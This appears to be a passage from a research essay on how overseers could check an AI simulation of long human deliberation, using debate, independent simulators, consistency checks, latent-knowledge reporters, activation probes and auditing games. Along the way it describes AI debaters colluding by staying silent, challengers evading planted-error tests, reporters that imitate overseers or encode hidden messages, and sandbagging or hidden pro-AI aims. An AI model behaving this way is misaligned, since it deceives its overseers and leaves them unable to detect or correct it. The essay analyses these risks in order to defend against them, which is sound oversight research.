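Contested questions are closer to those in a long reflection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a study of debates over disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 among sceptical judges, who needed the correction more. The same could happen in a dispute about sub-debate 18,204. The judges would be deciding a factual question, what a human group would conclude, but a judge who thinks digital minds have no rights may find it hard to believe that other people would disagree.

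AI debaters may be less persuasive when they argue against their own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this effect on subjective questions, though only with AI judges. If both debaters lean towards giving digital minds rights, the one assigned to argue that real people would refuse those rights may argue less well.

Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. These tricks moved judgments 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tricks changed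 at least one AI judge's judgment, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training AIs to win debates would reward them for finding more effective tricks.

Checking is also harder because the checkers already know what the simulator concluded. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each, on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. One group also got the model's suggestions on what to look up. That group was right 73% of the time and the other 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many had treated not finding contradicting evidence as confirmation.

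In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants saw one argument for each answer, a minimal form of debate. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The researchers hadn't tested longer debates, but they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat consulting a frontier model that chooses its own answer. Checkers can reduce judges' bias by asking them whether most human groups would answer yes or no, without revealing the recorded finding or which AI is defending the record.

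The AIs could instead cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that they reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. In a dispute about a late generation, they could look for a point that people today can test, such as whether a conclusion follows from two stated principles.

### What has to be true of the two AIs

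Nearly all the guarantees assume that one debater is honest. Barnes and colleagues told judges that exactly one side was trying to be helpful and make true claims. In a real dispute, both sides might be wrong about sub-debate 18,204. Using panels to measure human answers avoids some of this problem, because the checkers learn the true figure even if neither AI predicted it. But panels don't help with an error that no challenger reports.

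Collusion is a particular danger with this verdict. If the question is whether AI successors should inherit the future, both debaters may prefer the same answer, and the challenger can help the defender just by staying silent. The protocols reward the challenger for winning, but a small reward might not outweigh what it stands to gain from the handover. The checkers could let opponents of the handover build and run several challengers, since one honest and capable challenger is enough. To discourage frivolous objections, they could penalize each one, much as Barnes and Christiano deducted a little from debaters' scores for choosing where the debate went next.

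One way to test the challengers is to plant errors in a copy of the record. If a challenger finds 45 of 50 altered sub-debates, its failure to object to an unaltered one is some evidence that the sub-debate is free of errors. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a dishonest challenger that recognises the test would report only the planted errors.

Protocols differ in how evenly matched the debaters must be. The original theory gave both unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can be much weaker than its opponent, as long as the whole process is on record. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator needs more computation than the prover. The gap in skill between the AI and its overseer also matters in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games, in which debate had the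 highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised AI became more capable.

In debates about a simulated reflection, general ability matters less than knowing what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate them. A challenger can notice that real people would have held out longer in sub-debate 18,204 only if it predicts people better than the simulator does, at least on that point. The six models in Jang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Korean nuclear poll all missed the real result in the same direction. If the challenger has learned the same mistakes about people as the simulator, it can honestly read every transcript and find nothing to dispute.

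## Comparing simulators built independently

To look for mistakes that a simulator and its challenger share, checkers could ask several teams to build simulators separately, have each simulator run the same declared reflection, and compare the verdicts.

If six simulators all put support for the handover near 58%, then probably either humans would have ended up near 58% too or the simulators share an error, because unrelated errors are unlikely to produce the same percentage. Unrelated errors can easily produce the same majority for or against, so checkers should compare percentages and individual findings as well as majorities.

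Disagreement between simulators is easier to interpret than agreement. If one simulator averages 58% over many runs and another averages 44%, at least one of them is wrong, because both are predicting the same deliberation. The comparison should use averages because single runs can differ by chance, and by a lot if the human deliberation itself could have gone several ways. Agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness the less independent the simulators are.

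### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, a software engineering method much older than language models, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a component called a voter compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. Some engineers proposed treating agreement as proof of correctness. They would run two versions on huge numbers of test cases and accept every output on which both agreed, so nobody would have to work out the right answers.

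Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

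Twenty-three of the programs gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers had examined all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem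 are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average failure rate from 387 in a million for a single program to 131 in a million for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

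Simulators with correlated errors can therefore still be useful. But both experiments had a trusted program to compare with. Without one, programs that failed in the same way would have agreed and so appeared correct.

### What six simulators are worth

Suppose each simulator's error has variance s², and any two simulators' errors have correlation r. The average of n simulators then has an error variance of s²·[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, compared with s²/n if they were independent. The effective number of independent simulators is therefore

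n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six simulators with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. (The expression under the line is the same factor that raised the number of panellists needed to detect a half-point lean.)

Correlated errors also make the simulators look more precise than they are. If each simulator is typically off by ten points and the correlation is 0.6, the error they all share is typically about 7.7 points and each simulator's own error is about 6.3. Only the individual errors show up in the spread between the six verdicts. Checkers who calculated a margin of error from that spread in the usual way would report 58% plus or minus five points, when the true margin is 16 points.

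So checkers can't work out r from the verdicts. They have to measure errors, which requires human answers. They could have several simulators and some human panels hold the same first-generation sub-debates, then see whether the simulators err on the same ones. But if the checkers score two simulators against the same panel, any chance variation in that panel's finding counts as an error for both, so even two perfectly faithful simulators would show an error correlation of 0.5. Giving each simulator its own panel for each sub-debate removes this problem but requires twice as many panels.

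### How alike the errors of language models are

Nobody has measured r for simulated deliberations, but plenty of evidence from simpler tasks shows that models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. With another 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

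More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Their measure allows for the fact that accurate models agree more simply by being right:

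κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It rose with accuracy on both test sets. If this holds for simulating people, the strongest simulators from six companies would be a poor choice for a comparison.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number directly. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The two models with the most correlated errors (0.60) were a Claude model and a Gemini model, which come from different companies.

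Other tasks give different correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average of 0.36 between 21 AI judges that checked labels for online shopping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives 0.64 to 0.67 for rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, using measures that limit the effect of extreme cases. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found 0.77 between three well-known models that forecast the answers to 568 questions about real events. This is what those figures would mean for six simulators:

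| Task | Error correlation | Six would count as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Relating two sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Rough numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.64–0.67 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem, for the same reason a shared panel would. An unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprising events too, and Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between them.

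Taking the majority view of the simulators wouldn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote the models that got it right.

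All of these studies except Kohli's mainly measure whether models are right. Li, Yu and Li (2026) come closer to measuring faithfulness in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* On questions where people disagree, they compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. Thirty-two models reproduced the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. They estimated that adding more similar models, however many, would never make the group do better than about four people. None of the models was playing a particular person, so a purpose-built simulator might do better. But the six models in the Korean reconstruction did play real citizens, and all missed the panel's result in the same direction.

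It is harder to say how alike models are when they write freely, as they would in a sub-debate. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

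Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look alike on this measure. Even among pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Their objection that nobody collected human answers for comparison matters more here. If most people would also say that time is a river, models that all say so are imitating people well. In a simulated reflection, similarity between simulators is a problem only where it exceeds the similarity between people.

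### Why more accurate groups may be less faithful

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides some evidence for combining models. Three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, answered each question alone and then discussed it in a chat until they agreed. The models estimated how many discs were in a jar, reviewed 100 research papers, looked for sabotage in the logs of an AI agent, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. In all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers.

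The models had to be different for discussion to help. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve through discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tried them. The best single model, working alone, beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks, but nobody could have picked it in advance, because it was Google's model for the jar and the football and Anthropic's for the papers.

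This shows that models from different developers know different things, which helps when the goal is a correct answer. The jar contains a fixed number of discs, so a group improves by getting closer to that number. But a simulated group should get closer to what people would say, including their mistakes. If human groups would typically guess 200 when there are 300 discs, a simulation that reports 290 is accurate but unfaithful. In a debate on digital minds, mixed models might catch each other's bad arguments and settle on a position that real people would take decades to reach, or would never reach.

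The research papers are a partial exception, because the right answer was the decision that human reviewers had made. Discussion made the models better at matching that decision. This suggests a safer use of mixed groups, in which the models discuss what a human panel would conclude instead of playing its members. The experiment also gives a reason to be wary of having models play the members. All 600 groups that discussed the papers reached agreement, which they had been instructed to try to do, whereas only about half of the human groups in Shao's comparison reached full consensus on a logic puzzle.

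Simulators that confer also stop being separate witnesses. Each team should therefore publish the root of its record before it sees anyone else's results.

### Passing the record from one simulator to another

Checkers can locate the important differences between two simulators by having one begin the reflection and the other finish it. Comparing only the verdicts doesn't show where the simulators diverge. Comparing two complete runs doesn't single out the important differences either, because nearly every transcript will differ after the first generation.

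Call the simulators A and B. A runs the first g generations. B then takes over A's record and runs the rest, following the same declared rules. Write W(g) for the average verdict when A hands over after generation g. W(0) is B's own verdict and W(40) is A's, and the gap between them splits into 40 steps:

W(40) − W(0) = [W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(40) − W(39)]

Each step shows how much the verdict changes when A runs one more generation in B's place. Checkers don't need to measure all 40. They can try a handover halfway, see which half contains more of the gap, and continue in that half, much as a referee does with two operators' fingerprints. Say A's verdict is 58% and B's is 44%, and the checkers try handovers after generations 20, 10, 5, 2 and 3, in that order:

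| A hands over after generation | Share in favour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (B runs everything) | 44% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 40 (A runs everything) | 58% |

Generation 3 accounts for ten of the 14 points. If chance shifts the result of a single run by one point, repeating each handover four times gives a standard error of half a point. The five handovers together then take as much computation as 16 complete reflections.

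The checkers now look inside generation 3, where both simulators can run the same 25,000 sub-debates from the same briefings. Two faithful simulators would reach different findings in about 5,000 of them, because human groups disagree with each other about 20% of the time. So each simulator runs every sub-debate 20 times, and the checkers look for large gaps between the two simulators' results, starting with the findings that later briefings cite most. In sub-debate 61,407, on whether each copy of a digital mind should have its own vote, 85% of A's groups say yes and 25% of B's do.

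People can still decide the question at this point, so the checkers give the sub-debate to 15 human panels. Twelve or 13 yes answers would support A, and three or four would support B. Seven or eight would suggest that both are wrong. If the large step came at generation 25, the checkers would know where the simulators disagree but have no panel that could settle the disagreement.

The handover itself can also create differences, because a model may respond differently to another model's text than to its own. As a control, the checkers can have another model reword A's briefings and then have A continue from the reworded versions. They should also repeat the search with B running first.

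Disagreements between simulators are a good guide to where human panels are most useful. Suppose A's usual finding is wrong in 250 of a generation's 25,000 sub-debates, and B makes 150 of the same errors and 100 others. The two then disagree on 200 sub-debates, and A is wrong in half of them, compared with 1% of all sub-debates. But the comparison doesn't reveal the 150 errors they share, so the checkers still need some panels to hold a random sample of sub-debates.

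### Testing one simulator against itself

Some checks need only one simulator and no human panels. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed a way to test models whose answers nobody can verify, such as a chess program that plays better than any person. They check whether inputs that are related in a known way produce outputs that are related as they should be. For example, if neither side can still castle, a chess program should give a position and its mirror image the same evaluation. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. They found violations in every kind of task they tried.

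With simulated people the difficulty is deciding what ought to stay the same, because people are inconsistent too. The framing of a briefing and the order of speakers can both influence them. A simulator that ignored such things would be more consistent than people and less faithful. The checks therefore fall into two kinds:

| Change to a sub-debate | What a faithful simulator's findings should do |
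| --- | --- |
| Different participant numbers in the transcript | Stay the same on average |
| Translation into another language and back, with the same participants | Stay the same on average |
| New random seeds | Vary as much as findings of different human panels |
| A different order of speakers | Shift as much as in human groups |
| A reworded question | Shift as much as in human groups |

The first two checks need no human data. Running a sub-debate a thousand times in each version will measure a shift to within about four percentage points. If 70% of groups approve a proposal when the simulator works in English and 55% do when it works in Korean, with the same English participants, the simulator is unfaithful in at least one language. The other three checks need human panels as a benchmark, though failing one badly would be suspicious even without them. For example, it is hard to believe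 that the outcome of a week of human discussion could depend mostly on who spoke first.

Repeated runs of one simulator can't replace runs of several independent simulators, because they share errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula for repeated judgments by a single model. Kohli found that nine models were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent ones after rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers or allowing more randomness. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94.

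Stricter tests use arithmetic. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate how harmful various false or disputed claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. The weak test requires the average person's mean rating to lie between the means for men and women, so if simulated men rate a claim 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the average person can't rate it 5. The strong test requires one fixed mix of men and women to explain the averages for every claim on a topic, since otherwise the answers can't all describe the same population.

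The models did badly. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording, 12 passed the weak test when the researchers required it to hold for 80% of claims, and two passed at 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test. A second check was whether the groups differed as people who know the subject would expect, with no difference on whether a circle is round, for example, and a clear difference on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 simulated women as rating the trivial claims noticeably more harmful than men did. Training on human answers, or including some in the prompt, generally improved results on the second check but not the first.

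A simulated reflection could use both checks, but the arithmetic applies only to private opinions before discussion. After discussion, a panel of six farmers and six programmers may support digital voting rights more than an all-farmer or all-programmer panel would, because each group supplies arguments the other lacked.

A useless simulator can also pass all of the invariance checks. One that always answered yes, for example, would give the same answer regardless of the language or the numbering of the participants.

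### What real independence would require

The first step is to use simulators from different companies, but a company's name doesn't show where its model came from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connected the two. Teams would have to disclose which existing models they started from and whether they trained on another model's output. Even that may not be enough, because judges from different model families are not always much less correlated than judges from the same family. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but in Kohli's study the difference was only about 0.05.

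Spiro suggests that the similarity comes from training on the same internet text, similar training from human feedback, and similar architectures. Goel and colleagues' early analysis suggests that changing the architecture alone may not help much. Using separate data seems more promising, especially data about how people behave in groups. Teams could collect recordings of human discussions from different countries and on different topics, without sharing them with each other. One team might train a language model on its recordings, while another builds a statistical model of how opinions shift in groups and uses a language model only to write the arguments.

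Each team could also write its own instructions and devise its own method for condensing findings into briefings. But all the teams need to use the same questions and the same kinds of participants, or their simulators would be predicting different deliberations. The teams therefore share a specification, and any ambiguity in it can mislead them all in the same way, as happened to the coding agents.

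If many candidate simulators are available, checkers can choose ones that are likely to fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately, after allowing for their length and the characters they used. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses shared less structure chose the same wrong answers somewhat less often on all ten sets of test questions. Differences in the responses' meaning didn't predict this. Groups of five chosen with the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The effect is modest, but outsiders can calculate the measure from transcripts alone.

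No test can certify that simulators are as independent as an irreversible decision might require. Butler and Finelli made this point about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses, independence predicts that both fail together once in 100 million, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm a rate that low. Simulators can be tested far less, because each test requires human panels, and there are none for the later generations.

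The simulators are also most likely to share errors in those generations. In generation 1, they can all draw on records of how people argue today, and a team with better records can correct a common mistake. In generation 30, every simulator has to guess how people would think after three centuries of debate that never happened. Six teams might find a correlation of 0.2 between their simulators' errors in generation 1 and reasonably count them as three independent simulators. If all six rely on the same present-day writing about the future in generation 30, they count as little more than one.

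## Asking the simulator what it knows about its own departures

In sub-debate 18,204, the farmer gave up a firmly held objection after a single reply. The simulator may have had good reason to expect more resistance, because language models learn from human writing how stubborn people can be. Developers then train the models to be agreeable, but this may change what they write more than what they have learned. If the simulator's internal calculations represent the farmer as unpersuaded while its text has the farmer give in, those calculations contain the evidence checkers need.

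AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask. A solution would recover only the information the simulator has, so if its model of farmers is wrong, an honest answer will repeat the error.

### A predictor and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So the designers add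 a reporter, a second output that draws on those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The designers train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope its answers will stay honest on harder ones. But two very different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. One, the direct translator, puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match whenever the person would be right. If a thief tampers with the camera in a way no human could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the other reports that it is safe.

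Christiano and colleagues call the second reporter the "human simulator", which is confusing here because a simulated reflection also needs a simulator of its participants, and the more human that simulator is, the better. The second reporter imitates the checkers, which they don't want, so "imitator" is a clearer name for it here.

### Why tested sub-debates can't separate them

In the reflection, the simulator is the predictor and the transcript replaces the footage. The checkers ask the reporter whether most groups of the specified participants would have reached the recorded finding. They train the reporter on early sub-debates that human panels have held, then ask about late ones that no present-day panel could hold.

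Panels do give the checkers one advantage over the vault's designers. An imitator that judged only by how convincing a transcript looks would lose points whenever a panel contradicted a convincing one. But a cleverer imitator can predict what the checkers would believe after using every method they have, including panels. Its answers to the question "Would real participants have reached this finding?" would compare with the translator's like this, assuming that the simulator has the right information:

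| Sub-debate | Training label | Translator | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 1, panels support the finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generation 1, convincing transcript, panels contradict it | No | No | No |
| Generation 30, convincing transcript, finding is right | None | Yes | Yes |
| Generation 30, convincing transcript, finding is wrong | None | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which has no label. Holding more panels would add cases like those in the first two rows.

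Poor labels would be worse than no labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people make systematic mistakes in the training data, the imitator scores higher than the translator because it copies the mistakes. Suppose the checkers gave generation-30 sub-debates to today's volunteers and trained the reporter on the results. The labels would reflect a present-day upbringing, so training would penalise a reporter that correctly described people brought up differently.

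Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if the strategy depends only on the agent's behaviour, even when all the feedback during training is correct. A strategy that treats equally capable agents alike can't favour the honest one. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the imitator, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. But checkers who trust a reporter because of its good record in generation 1 are relying on luck to have got an honest one.

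### Questions about the simulator's own workings

Christiano and colleagues consider only "narrow" questions, which have unambiguous answers that a person could understand. They care most about why things look the way they do. For example, if someone asks Bob for the capital of France and a tiny machine in his brain makes him say "Paris", the claim that he said it because he learned it at school would be plainly false.

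A transcript raises the same kind of question. Did the farmer concede because of the reply, or does the simulator tend to end disagreements at about that point whatever anyone has said? Checkers can answer this in any generation because it concerns a computation that took place, unlike the question of what people in generation 30 would have thought. They restore the simulator to its state just before the reply, substitute an irrelevant remark, and let it continue 100 times. If the farmer concedes in 90 of these runs, and also in 90 of 100 runs with the original reply, the content of the reply made no difference. Jang and colleagues used the same principle in their sealed monologues, where agents changed sides almost as often without hearing anyone else.

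The checkers could train a reporter on thousands of such reruns and then test it on new ones from generation 30. The reporter's answers would describe the simulator, not real people, and real people also sometimes concede because they are tired. Still, if most concessions in a run had nothing to do with the arguments, it would be hard to call the run a deliberation.

### A chain of delegates

The 2021 report also offers a version of indirect normativity, the approach behind Christiano's 2012 formula for an AI's goals. A person today can't judge the distant future, but they can judge the next 24 hours if an AI honestly answers questions such as whether they will be fed and safe. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the person use those answers to choose a delegate, by default a near-future version of themselves. That delegate chooses the next, and so on through a long chain, until the last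 delegate judges what the AI should do.

This demands much less of the AI than a simulated reflection does, although it resembles one with very short generations. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict the thoughts of distant future people "in any detail at all". The AI only has to keep people safe and preserve their options until real people have worked out what they want. A simulated reflection depends on detailed predictions, which this plan was designed to avoid.

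The difference also gives us less reason to think that the simulator has anything to report. The vault's predictor has to represent tampering somehow, or it would predict the wrong footage. Nobody has scored a simulator on people from generation 30, so nothing in its training forces it to represent what they would think. An honest reporter asked about sub-debate 731,904, in which four merged minds want to keep four votes, might answer that the simulator's output there was a guess. Answers like this would be valuable because the checkers would learn how much of the run was guesswork.

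Narrow questions also miss subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips, though no single step looks wrong. They tentatively suggest considering all the other adverts the person could equally well have watched. In nearly all of those cases the person doesn't care about paperclips, so the actual outcome is suspicious. Checkers could similarly rerun a reflection with many equally reasonable briefings. This might expose operators who had searched for a briefing that led to the handover, but not a bias that affects every run.

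### Proposals from the ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center held a competition for solutions after publishing the report. *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main types. A counterexample here is a conceivable AI for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. This standard is strict, since a method might fail on a conceivable AI and work on every real one, but several of the counterexamples seem quite likely to arise in a reflection.

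One family of methods trains the reporter on the judgments of better and better evaluators, such as hurried readers, careful readers, single panels and groups of 15 panels, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in the data, who could still be fooled. Labelling each judgment with the quality of its evaluator prevents this, but the checkers then have to ask for judgments at a quality level that never occurred in training, and nobody knows how the reporter will respond. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, training a language model across a range of oversight quality to elicit its concept of an ideal evaluator.

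Another proposal is to begin with a simple predictor, for which honest translation may be the easiest strategy, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor becomes more complex. The checkers might update it after each simulated generation. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor can acquire an entirely new way of predicting, and that imitation may then be easier to learn than a second translation. For example, a simulator might base its first few generations on records of how people argue and its later ones on science fiction. A reporter that had learned to translate the first method would have to learn to translate the second from scratch.

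Some entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree. This helps only if some of the reporters are translators, and if imitation is easier to learn, most will be imitators. Others proposed training the reporter in artificial worlds where the designers know every answer. For a reflection, these could be invented societies whose members follow fixed rules of persuasion. But a reporter could be honest about invented societies and still imitate the checkers when asked about real people.

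A cleverer idea is to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help more than an imitator's, which add little. But a reporter could pass information in code through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the Alignment Research Center's example. Almost every question about generation 30 is also one nobody can check.

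Other proposals would penalise any reporter that helps predict human behaviour, on the grounds that an imitator must contain a model of people. The published counterexample is an imitator so scrambled that nobody can extract that model. In a simulated reflection, the proposals fail even without this counterexample, because an honest reporter on simulated people also has to know how people behave.

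### Reading opinions from activations

The most direct way around the theorem is to examine the simulator's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict a fact from these activations. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which used models' internal representations to forecast votes, cites a 2025 study in which probes and similar internal methods were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than methods that used only the models' outputs, with an average improvement of 40% across three models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for true statements carried over reasonably well to new kinds of question after limited training.

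Those experiments concern facts with known answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) came closer to simulating a participant by testing whether a model represents differences of opinion between groups that it fails to express. Robbani used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and a large set of American surveys by the Pew Research Center to compare 169 groups defined by pairs of characteristics, such as age and party. At each of 1,089 places inside the model, he measured whether groups with similar opinions in the surveys also had similar representations.

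In several places they did. One small component matched the survey pattern significantly for all six pairs of characteristics, though only weakly for race combined with religion. A probe on that component came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did. But the model hardly used this information. Giving the model a completely different identity in the prompt moved its predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. So a model can hold better information about people than its simulated answers show, as the example of the farmer assumes.

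The probe still recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any particular question. Checkers might use such a probe to estimate a simulator's average error on opinions, but not to decide whether farmers would resist the argument in sub-debate 18,204 more than programmers would. The experiment also used isolated survey questions, and a person's response to an argument may be harder to find in the activations than an opinion.

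Training a probe also takes labels. The checkers' 300 panels would provide only 300 group findings, and a second panel would contradict about a fifth of them. Robbani's probe took 128 numbers as input, and a probe that size could easily fit chance patterns in so few noisy labels. It would be better to train the probe on existing records of human discussions, by stopping each one partway and having the probe predict who later changed sides, and to keep the panels for testing. Even then, a probe that works in generation 1 might be detecting what a present-day panel would conclude, which is the imitator's answer. Looking inside the simulator gives the checkers more evidence about which reporter they have, but it doesn't give them a label for the last row of the table.

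### Training the simulator to admit doubts

Checkers could also ask the simulator whether it has departed from what humans would conclude. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a paper on simulated opinions, mentions a known gap in which a model's answer contradicts its own judgment of that answer. After each sub-debate, the operators could ask a copy of the simulator for the probability that a human panel would reach the recorded finding.

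How they reward these statements matters a great deal. If admitting a doubt lowered the simulator's score for the transcript, training would teach it to keep quiet. If every admission earned a reward, it would confess to faults it didn't have. A penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if a panel reaches the finding and 0 if it doesn't, avoids both problems. When the true share of agreeing panels is q, the expected penalty is

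(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The simulator can't change the second term, so it does best by reporting its real estimate. If its estimate is that 40% of panels will agree, reporting 0.4 gives a lower average penalty than reporting 0.9.

The checkers can then test whether the simulator's admissions are informative. Suppose it flags a tenth of its early findings as doubtful, and the checkers run 150 panels on flagged findings and 150 on unflagged ones. If 45% of the flagged findings and 20% of the others fail to match the panels, the 25-point difference is almost five times its standard error, so the flags would be informative. The unflagged findings would differ from human panels about as often as human panels differ from each other. The reward still depends on panels, though. There is no y in generation 30, and a simulator trained this way could keep reporting what a present-day panel would do.

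A simulator might also have acquired an unintended aim, such as favouring AI successors. Researchers test methods for finding hidden traits with auditing games, in which one team alters a model and another tries to discover whether and how. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For a reflection, the first team could secretly train ten of 20 copies of the simulator to lean towards the handover. Identifying eight of the ten without flagging an unaltered copy would be a good result, but with so few copies the auditors' true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A lean that arose by itself may also be harder to find than one trained in deliberately.

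### What written reasoning still reveals

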